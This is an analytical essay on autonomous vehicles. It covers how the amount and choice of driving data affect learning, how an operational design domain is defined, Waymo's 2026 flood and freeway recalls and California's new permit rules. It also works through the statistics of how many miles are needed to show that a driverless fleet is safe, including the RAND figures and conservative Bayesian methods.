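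Newer work suggests that the exponent depends considerably on model design. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners that output a single path with diffusion planners, which can represent several valid paths. Returns diminished for the single-path planners, while the diffusion planners kept improving up to the largest training set. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that large pretrained models can do worse than small specialized ones when trained only on drivers' actions. When the models were also trained to predict the next camera images, they gained more from extra data, in training sets of up to 70 million frames.

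The choice of data matters at least as much as the amount. Zheng and colleagues kept the total at 2 million clips but raised the number showing one rare kind of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836, which cut the error on that lane change by 33%. By their overall curve, cutting the average error by that much would take about eight times as much data of every kind. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) fitted a separate curve for each of several groups of clips and always added the next clip from the group with the largest predicted gain. This method matched the result of the full training set with 42% fewer clips.

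### Tesla's 10 billion miles

Tesla has far more driving data than anyone else, so it is the natural test of whether mileage alone is enough. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD*. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) gives his earlier figure as 6 billion. In January, customers' cars had covered a little over 7 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 feature. By late April they were adding about 29 million miles a day, and in May the total passed 10 billion.

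Tesla's cars did not reach Level 4 when the total passed 10 billion miles. Customers still had to supervise them, and Musk had put off unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. The scaling curves give no reason to expect a threshold, because a power law has no mileage at which the error suddenly drops, whatever the exponent. Going from 6 to 10 billion miles cuts the error by 5% with an exponent of 0.1 and by 9% with Zheng and colleagues' 0.188, though neither exponent comes from Tesla's models.

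There is also a dispute about which miles count. Tesla's total counts miles driven with the feature on, but Musk was talking about training data, and a mile becomes training data only if Tesla collects the recording and uses it. Only 3.7 billion of the miles were in cities, where crashes are more common. Waymo makes a stronger objection, calling the route from driver assistance to full autonomy "a false summit" and arguing that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that human supervisors handle without noticing. Waymo competes with Tesla and has a head start in driverless miles, so its view is not neutral. Still, it runs a much larger driverless service with about a fiftieth of Tesla's mileage. Its maps, extra sensors and limited ODD help, so the comparison shows only that total mileage is a poor guide to which company is ready.

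Tesla points to its safety record. Its safety page reported one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Electrek objects that Tesla counts crashes differently from the federal data it uses for comparison, and Carscoops objects that most of the supervised miles were on highways. Because a person was supervising the car, the figure also reflects the car and driver together.

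Tesla has billions of supervised miles to learn from, but its driverless operation is limited to a small robotaxi service. The service's cars in Austin had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles through February, which Electrek estimates is about four times the human rate in similar conditions. Musk says Tesla's Cybercabs also still get stuck.

### Knowledge from outside driving data

The conclusion of Mobileye's proof could change if it took into account that rare cases are often related. In the proof, the label of each rare example can be chosen at random, so learning one rare case doesn't help the network with any other. In real driving, learning to respond to a road worker's sign can help with a crossing guard's paddle. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive with under 100 hours of training, and they list better reasoning as one way to overcome the curse of rarity, including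 through models pretrained on large amounts of text and images.

Some experiments suggest that ordinary data can help with unfamiliar scenarios. Zheng and colleagues left two kinds of scenario out of training, one of them steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 training clips, the model did badly on both. With 2 million clips that still contained neither, its error on them was close to its error on similar scenarios it had trained on, apparently because it had learned highway driving and steering around obstacles separately and could combine them.

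Other researchers have transferred what a model learns in simulation to real driving. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a pretrained model that was trained further by trial and error in simulation and never on real driving data. On nuScenes, a standard set of real recordings, its paths were closer on average to the human drivers' than those of any earlier method in the comparison. This is impressive transfer, but nuScenes holds only about 15 hours of driving, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle rare scenarios.

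The evidence that reasoning models handle rare scenes better is encouraging but still weak. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six models on unusual scenes without further training. Two of the three reasoning models beat all the conventional ones, but the third, AutoVLA, had the largest average path error of all six. The best model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, had an average path error of 3.30, against 10.04 for the best conventional model. Most of the average scores, including the best, were still in the range for ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) later ran Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings from India and from bad weather in Northern Europe, where its reasoning also failed.

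Waymo already uses a model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, to interpret scenes far outside its normal training data. Waymo's example is an officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. The company finds such models too slow and too weak in spatial judgment to control the car, so they only provide input to the faster system that does. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The article points out that this standard favors Waymo, which has a head start, and that rapid advances in AI could open a faster path. The November recall over officers' hand signals shows that having such a model in the car does not yet guarantee the right response to an officer directing traffic.

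## Setting the operating limits and deriving the data they demand

The choice of data matters at least as much as the amount, so a developer needs a list of what to collect, starting from the operational design domain (ODD). A service that never runs in snow needs only enough snow data for its cars to recognize snow. Turning the rest of the ODD into a list takes some arithmetic and a good deal of judgment.

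### Writing down the limits

PAS 1883, which the British standards body BSI published in 2020, and the later ISO 34503 sort the attributes of an ODD into the same three groups. Scenery covers the road, including its type, junctions, surface and any roadwork. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne matter such as smoke and dust, and radio and satellite-positioning signals. Dynamic elements cover traffic, other road users and the automated vehicle's own speed.

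For each attribute, the developer lists the values a car might encounter. The table is a shortened example for a robotaxi service in one city. A real one would have dozens of attributes.

| Group | Attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Residential street, main road, freeway, freeway ramp |
| Scenery | Junction | None, traffic light, stop sign, roundabout |
| Scenery | Roadwork | None, shoulder closed, lane closed, road closed |
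| Scenery | Surface | Dry, damp, wet, standing water |
| Environment | Light | Day, dusk or dawn, lit night, unlit night |
| Environment | Weather | Clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Moving objects | Traffic | Sparse, moderate, dense, stop-and-go |
| Moving objects | Special road users | None, pedestrian or cyclist, emergency vehicle, person directing traffic |

It is easy to choose values so broad that they hide gaps in the data. "Damp" is a separate value from "dry" and "wet" because it is easy to overlook. "Lane closed" is too broad because it covers a row of cones, a concrete barrier and a truck with a flashing arrow. A developer with hundreds of barrier scenes and no cone scenes would count that value as covered.

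The developer also needs a rule for anything not in the table, such as wildfire smoke or a loose horse. Treating it as outside the ODD is cautious, but this works only if the car can tell when it meets something not in the table.

### Counting the combinations

Eight attributes with four values each give 4^8, or 65,536, combinations. Some cannot occur, since freeways have no stop signs and a road doesn't stay dry in heavy rain, but tens of thousands remain. Adding a ninth attribute, such as the car's own speed in four bands, raises the total to 262,144. Describing the ODD in more detail therefore reduces the share of combinations that a data set of a given size can include.

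A common alternative is to require every pair of values instead of every full combination. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 448. A ninth attribute raises the total to 576. With eight attributes, each scene covers 28 pairs of values at once. If every combination could occur on the road, a standard statistical design of 32 scenes would cover all 448 pairs, and 32 scenes would still be enough with nine attributes.

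Testing only pairs of values is less adequate for driving than for ordinary software, where testers often stop at pairs because most faults depend on one or two settings. The eight attributes have 3,584 triples of values, and 32 scenes can include at most 1,792 of them, so at least half go untested. A car might handle a closed lane on a freeway, a closed lane at night and a freeway at night, and still fail at a closed freeway lane at night.

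Pairs also miss anything the attributes leave out. The table has a value for a person directing traffic, but none for losing sight of that person after an instruction, as happened in the collision behind Waymo's hand-signal recall. Adding a "view blocked" attribute would help a little, but a list of conditions doesn't record the order of events, which matters here.

### Setting a minimum for each kind of situation

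Most recorded driving is clear, dry and uneventful and doesn't follow a planned set of 32 scenes, so the developer has to decide how many scenes of each kind are enough. That number depends on exposure and on severity, which is how likely a failure is to hurt someone.

Suppose the developer decides that no kind of situation should lead to more than one injury per 100 million miles. If cars meet a closed freeway lane every 2,000 miles, and one failure in 200 injures somebody, the system can fail at one closure in 250 and stay within that limit. A system that fails at that rate has about a 5% chance of handling 750 closures without a failure, so the developer needs about 750 scenes of closed freeway lanes, all handled correctly. In general, the number of scenes needed is about three divided by the acceptable failure rate. All the inputs in the table are invented for illustration.

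| Situation | Miles between encounters | Failures that injure someone | Acceptable failure rate | Scenes needed | Ordinary miles to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in on a freeway | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 | 6 million |
| Cones close a freeway lane | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 250 | 750 | 1.5 million |
| Officer directs traffic by hand | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 million |
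| Standing water on a fast road | 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 150 | 15 million |

The mileage in the last column depends on a situation's severity and allowance, but not on its rarity. Cars meet a rare situation less often, so the system can fail in a larger share of encounters and the developer needs fewer scenes, but each scene takes proportionally longer to find. A longer tail of situations still raises the mileage, because each kind gets a smaller allowance. With ten times as many kinds and the same overall target, each gets a tenth of the allowance, and the developer must drive ten times as far.

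Ordinary driving is the slowest way to fill such a list, so a developer would look for standing water or stage it. The scenes in the table are only for checking, so the developer must keep them out of training. No formula of this kind gives the number of training scenes needed, because that depends on how fast a particular network learns a particular thing. Experiments like the one Zheng and colleagues ran on a rare lane change are a better guide to that number.

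### Marking what is excluded

The last step is to mark which values in the table are outside the ODD. If this service excludes standing water, the number of combinations falls from 65,536 to 49,152 and 28 of the 448 pairs disappear, but the developer still needs data on flooded roads.

Excluding flooded roads from the operating limits changes the data the developer needs. The car no longer has to drive through water, but it has to recognize water early enough to stop, so the developer still needs scenes of flooded roads at various water depths and vehicle speeds. The developer also needs scenes of roads that only look flooded, such as wet asphalt reflecting the sky. Without them, the car might stop for every shiny road, which is also dangerous where traffic is fast.

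Some exclusions are easier to enforce than others. A company can use the map to keep its cars out of a neighborhood or off a class of road, and it can close the service at midnight. Heavy rain is harder to exclude because the company depends on forecasts. The company can't plan around a burst water main, a crew that moves its cones or a police officer who decides to stop traffic. These can occur during a trip even if the ODD excludes them, and the car then has to detect that it has left its limits.

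### The flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the flood swept it into a creek. The weakness was in how the car responded to the water it had detected.

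Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather-based controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions that carry a high risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The May 6 filing covered 3,791 vehicles, with a final remedy still in development. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to amend the report because it had not supplied a remedy.

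The narrower limits held for a month, until a storm flooded roads in Atlanta on May 20 and another empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said the roads flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet for bad weather. The company stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been closed since late April.

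A passenger in Atlanta gave AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, a worse account than Waymo's. She said her taxi tried to pull over for safety into a church parking lot that was also flooded, and that a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she is right, the car had to choose a dry place to stop as well as recognize the flood. Weather controls would not help if a broken water main flooded the road, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do in that case.

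### The freeway recalls

Waymo tested on California freeways for years before it carried the public on them, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Public freeway rides began in November 2025, and by the fall of 2026 the service used freeways in five areas.

Waymo told NHTSA that in Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day until it had found the causes.

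The Phoenix closures were scheduled, so better information about planned roadwork could have kept the cars away, and some of Waymo's first measures took this approach. The Bay Area cars drove through a visible line of cones. If they did so to avoid other freeway hazards, one of the two causes Waymo gave, the failure involved a freeway, a closed lane and another hazard together, a combination that checking conditions only in pairs could easily miss.

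Waymo decided on a recall on June 8. According to NHTSA's letter to the company, the recall covered all 3,871 vehicles able to use freeways without a driver, and Waymo again reduced the ODD as an interim measure. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadwork and enabled its remote staff to do more to help cars that had entered a zone. The update reached all affected vehicles between June 16 and June 29. According to Waymo, cars began returning to freeways on June 25, about a month before Holt reported that they were back.

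Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Three of those entries were presumably on November 5, when three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280 and, according to Rivers, briefly went onto the shoulder to do so. That same day, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes marked as closed with cones.

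That update is described as reducing exposure, which means sending cars past fewer closures. This narrows the ODD but doesn't help a car that meets a closure anyway. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the three cars on November 9 met closures that Waymo could have known about.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on November 11 after concluding that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the incursions, and announced the restriction on November 17. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the other states too, where the order had no force. On November 19 it filed the new recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles, including the sixth-generation system that the June recall had left out. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo had not finished a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

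Before California reopens its freeways to driverless Waymo cars, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep collecting the scenes it lacks.

None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury, as Waymo has stressed. Under the invented numbers in the second table, a fleet that drove 100,000 freeway miles a day would meet 50 closures a day and could wrongly enter one every five days while staying within its injury allowance. Waymo's cars entered one about every four days, and California called that an imminent hazard. A developer that sets its minimums from injuries alone can therefore meet its own target and still lose permission to operate. Workers on foot behind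 the cones deserve more protection than an average over all miles gives them, so a developer should probably count each entry into an occupied work zone as a serious failure, whether or not it hurts anyone.

As an interim remedy, Waymo can remove freeways from the map completely, which keeps its cars out of closed freeway lanes. It could not remove floods in the same way, because the limit depended on forecasting where the water would be. Staying off freeways makes every long trip slower, while weather limits make the service unavailable only during storms.

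### California's mileage and permit rules

California rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, about three weeks before Waymo's cars drove into the Bay Area work zones. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

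The minimum for light vehicles, 50,000 miles per phase, is small enough that ten cars driving 200 miles a day would finish a phase in 25 days. At the illustrative rates above, and if all the miles were on suitable roads, they would meet about 25 closed freeway lanes and five officers directing traffic, and probably no flooded road. Injuries are far rarer, so 50,000 miles provide almost no evidence about them. The mileage is better understood as an entry requirement, and the DMV puts more weight on the safety case, which every applicant must now describe. The law firm Covington counts 14 safety areas that this description must address. The DMV grants a commercial permit only if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

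Cannon (2026) reports in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that truck developers may count up to 400,000 miles from other jurisdictions if they drove them in an ODD comparable to the Californian one and have equivalent safety data, such as crash reports and system failures. At least 100,000 miles must be driven on California's public roads. These figures seem to apply to each phase, which would match Covington's total of a million miles before commercial driverless service, including 200,000 in California.

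"Comparable" is a difficult word to apply. Kodiak ran its first trucks outside the Sunbelt this spring, on Interstate 70 in Ohio. A description by road type and speed limit alone would match that road to a Californian interstate. Adding weather, grades and traffic would separate the two, and the developer would also have to compare how often each condition occurs. A truck that met fog twice in 400,000 miles has operated inside an ODD that includes fog, but has produced little training data or evidence about driving in it. A regulator could reasonably ask for an exposure table for both places.

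California also sets some of the limits itself. Heavy trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as freight hubs, distribution centers and fueling stations. The California DMV kept this restriction because residential neighborhoods, school zones and city centers are complex places to drive, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department dropped a plan to make companies submit every route after they objected that the list would be a burden to maintain. Driverless trucks also may not carry hazardous materials that require a warning placard, bulk liquids, oversize loads or, at first, belongings for household moves.

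Covington counts seven changes that require a company to modify its permit, ranging from the level of automation to the days of operation. Each modification brings further mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements. For driverless testing, approval also restarts the permit's two-year term. The rule is reasonable, since a service that adds Sundays or a new road type will meet situations that its earlier miles did not include. But it also gives companies a reason to ask for a wide ODD at the beginning, when they have the least data to support it, and the DMV will have to resist that when it reviews the safety case.

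The April rules also allow the DMV to tighten the limits by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it, without withdrawing the whole permit. The November order was a similar restriction, closing the freeways to Waymo's driverless cars but leaving the surface streets open. The rules may not last in their current form. According to Covington, the California Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, have vowed to sue, and leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules.

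Under one provision, local emergency officials can change the ODD within minutes by sending a company an electronic message that closes an area. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. That should help at a large fire or a flooded underpass, once an official knows about it and has sent the message. An officer who starts a traffic break on a freeway is unlikely to have time to do that, so the car behind has to recognize the patrol car and stay back.

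## How many miles it takes to show safety

A developer can finish one of California's testing phases in 50,000 miles, and Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Either distance is hard to interpret without calculating which crash rates it rules out. The same calculation, with closures instead of miles, produced the figure of 750 closed freeway lanes in the table of minimums.

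### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has crashes of some kind at an average rate of λ per mile, that the rate never changes, and that one crash makes the next neither more nor less likely. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

The chance of no crashes is e^(−λn). If the car covers n miles without a crash, a high λ becomes hard to believe, because such a car would probably have crashed by then. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

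e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer with a million crash-free miles can claim, with 95% confidence, a crash rate below 3 per million miles. Showing that the rate is below a given benchmark requires a number of crash-free miles equal to 3 divided by that benchmark. Åsljung (2022) applies the same rule to hours in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, where a system must run for 3 million hours without an accident to show a rate below one per million hours.

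The 3 assumes 95% confidence and no crashes. It falls to 0.7 at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to 4.6 at 99%. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 with one crash and 6.3 with two.

A developer should choose the length of the test before it starts. Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark, and its developer plans to test for 3/λ miles but extends the test to 4.7/λ if one crash occurs. The car then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension raises the chance more.

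### The RAND study

The best-known use of this model is *Driving to safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. They used the 2013 American traffic death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark and asked three questions about it.

First, they asked how far cars must drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, and C is the confidence level, the answer is

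n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

A slightly different form of the rule of three gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

"Driving to Safety" (RAND, 2016) also calculates how far automated cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. The standard error of a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x. Setting that to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for 96 deaths to be expected.

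The third question was how far cars must drive to show that they are better than people, if they really are 20% better. With H for the human rate and λ for the cars' true rate, the formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The z-value of 1.645 limits to 5% the chance that a car no safer than human drivers passes the test. The z-value of 0.842 gives a car that is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. Together they require a test of 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion miles, but the safer car would then fail half the time.

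| Miles needed to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The journal article gives the same figures as the RAND report that preceded it. It adds that developers will change the cars during a years-long test, which may mean driving even more miles. It discloses that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and says that neither he nor Google influenced the work.

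The third answer depends heavily on how much better the cars are. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Showing a large improvement takes far fewer, but the formula relies on an approximation that needs about 30 events, more than a very safe fleet would have. With exact Poisson probabilities, a fleet that causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 580 million miles for at least an 80% chance of passing. The mileage also depends on the safety standard, and Kalra and Paddock point out that a regulator could accept cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the regulator allowed a rate up to 20% worse, and the cars were really 20% better, the 11 billion miles would fall to 2.8 billion.

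The fleet of 100 cars now looks very small. At 200 miles a day each, 4,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in less than a year, and 20,000 would cover 11 billion in about eight years. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, made a similar objection on a mailing list for safety engineers, calling the 400 years that 100 cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow cars onto the road in large numbers, not whether cars already there have turned out safe. He compared this with certifying a new airliner, where the regulator has to decide in advance whether the new type will have few accidents, even though most large types have had few.

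I think both are right, but about different decisions. A large fleet makes it practical to drive that many miles, but if the cars were no safer than human drivers, a test of 8.8 billion miles would involve 96 deaths.

### A ladder from injuries to deaths

Less severe crashes are more common, so a developer can gather evidence about their rate in far fewer miles. Waymo publishes crash benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates. The table applies the rule of three to these benchmarks and adds the national death rate as the last step.

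| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.3 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 2.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.21 | 14 million | 23 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 435 million |

The steps use slightly different units. Waymo's benchmarks count vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice, while the last row counts people killed on all American roads, including motorcyclists. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so a developer that compared its own crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make its fleet look 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

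By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. This is close to the 275 million miles needed to show safety, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

California's 50,000 miles are far below the first step. If a car has no injury crashes in that distance, the upper limit on its injury-crash rate is 3/50,000, or 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human benchmark. A car that had injury crashes ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of finishing a phase without one. For serious injuries, a phase without a crash excludes only rates above about 285 times the human benchmark.

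Miles from the first phase are even weaker evidence of safety, because a safety driver prevents some of the crashes. An analyst can simulate what the car would have done if nobody had taken over, but the result depends on the simulation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that the same problem arises when software intervenes, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake.

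### What breaks the estimate

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but developers keep updating the software. Waymo updated its software on September 17 and again on November 6. Even if it released nothing in between, 4,488 cars driving 200 miles a day would have covered about 45 million miles on the first version, enough to learn something about the rate of serious injuries but not of deaths. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is standard practice in vehicle safety research and is a fair way to measure past safety. It provides weaker evidence about a new release, which could have a fault that none of the earlier ones had.

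A new ODD causes the same difficulty. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so its 271.3 million miles are not evidence that its cars are safe there, and none of its large markets gets much snow. A new city is a smaller change, but the mileage count for that city alone starts from zero. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June, too few to show that the rate of serious-injury crashes there is below the human rate, even if there were none.

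A system can look safer than it is if it drives mostly where crashes are less common. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. If a system drove only in Phoenix, and as well as people there, comparing it with the combined benchmark of 3.77 would make it seem to cut injury crashes by 48%. Waymo corrects for this by weighting the human rate by where its cars drive, down to small areas within a city. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot correct for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

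The human rate is uncertain too. Waymo raises its injury benchmark because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the first step of the ladder would be 1.2 million miles instead of 0.8 million. Kalra and Paddock add that the human rate changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Sampling error in the benchmark matters much less, since Waymo calculated that adding human data beyond 100 million miles hardly changes the result.

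Crashes may also come in groups, because every car runs the same software. On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove into Bay Area work zones. If a kind of failure always came in groups of seven, there would be only a seventh as many separate chances to see it, so a developer would need seven times as many miles without one to rule out the same average rate.

In 2013, Americans reported about 71 crash injuries for every death. This ratio can be used to estimate a fleet's deaths from its injuries only if the fleet has the same mix of crashes as human drivers. Otherwise, 80% fewer injuries may not mean 80% fewer deaths. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, and an ADS cannot drive drunk, so it might reduce deaths by more than injuries.

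The mix could also shift the other way. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 96% for collisions at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, so its remaining crashes are a different mix from those of human drivers. A machine can also fail in ways that people seldom do. The 11 entries into closed freeway lanes last fall added no injuries to the count, but a car that enters a lane where a crew is working could kill several people at once. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category partly because a system whose rare crashes were nearly all fatal would look safe in a count of serious injuries alone.

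### Starting from prior confidence

RAND's calculation uses the car's mileage and nothing else the engineers know about it. Its "95% confidence" means that a car with a death rate right at the limit would have had a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, which is not the probability that the car is safe. A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the car is safer than human drivers. It starts with a probability for each possible crash rate, called the prior, and updates it with the miles driven. But a record with no deaths contains little information, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, which nobody can justify in full detail.

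*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only two statements. One is the probability, θ, that the car already meets an engineering goal, ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The other is a minimum rate that no car can go below, because tires and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the car's safety.

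For a record with no deaths, the worst prior has only two possibilities. Either the car only just meets the goal, with probability θ, or its rate is just above the limit p that the developer wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

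Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than people, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as people. The odds in the car's favor start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, a 2.1-fold increase. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. The table applies the same formula to other starting points.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people |
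|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much the prior contributes. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test miles. The 69 million miles are a weak test by themselves, since a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing them without a death. The required mileage depends much less on the safety goal than on the assessor's initial confidence that the car meets it. If the goal were ten times safer than human drivers instead of 100 times, the requirement would rise only from 69 million to 76 million miles.

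Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. This is reasonable for a sensor or computer failure but less convincing for the failures in the recalls. The car in San Antonio drove on after detecting the flood, and a subsystem that stops the car helps only if something triggers it. I would find 90% confidence hard to defend for an ADS that is new to its ODD.

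A single death sharply raises the required mileage. With the same 90% prior, the formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the simple Poisson rule. This is because the worst prior changes. Under the new one, a car that meets its goal has a death rate at the floor of one per quadrillion miles, so one death is very strong evidence against it. If a company blamed the death on bad luck and asked to continue testing, a regulator could use this number to say how much more driving that would take.

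Zhao and colleagues also worked out how far evidence carries over to a new city or software version. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than if the assessor had started afresh with the original 90% prior. This is because starting afresh assumes 90% confidence that the new version itself meets the goal, while the other case assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one. The worst prior includes the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is bad, and no amount of driving with the old version can rule that out.

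Bev Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about airliners in 1993, before robotaxis. They showed that, with a target of one accident per billion hours, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had. By the rule of three, showing that rate from flying alone would take 3 billion hours without an accident. Strigini still holds that strong claims are hard to prove and depend heavily on confidence from before the driving starts. He concedes that the calculation assumes an unchanging system, which is normally wrong, but thinks it is useful because it shows how overoptimistic a claim is even under the best conditions.

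In recent work by the same group, Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned path or intervenes. A log might contain 50,000 decisions and four mistakes without showing whether each mistake was a needless intervention or a failure to intervene. Salako and Muhammad prove that even assessors who try to be cautious can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log. A developer that wants to use its miles as evidence should therefore record the type of each error.

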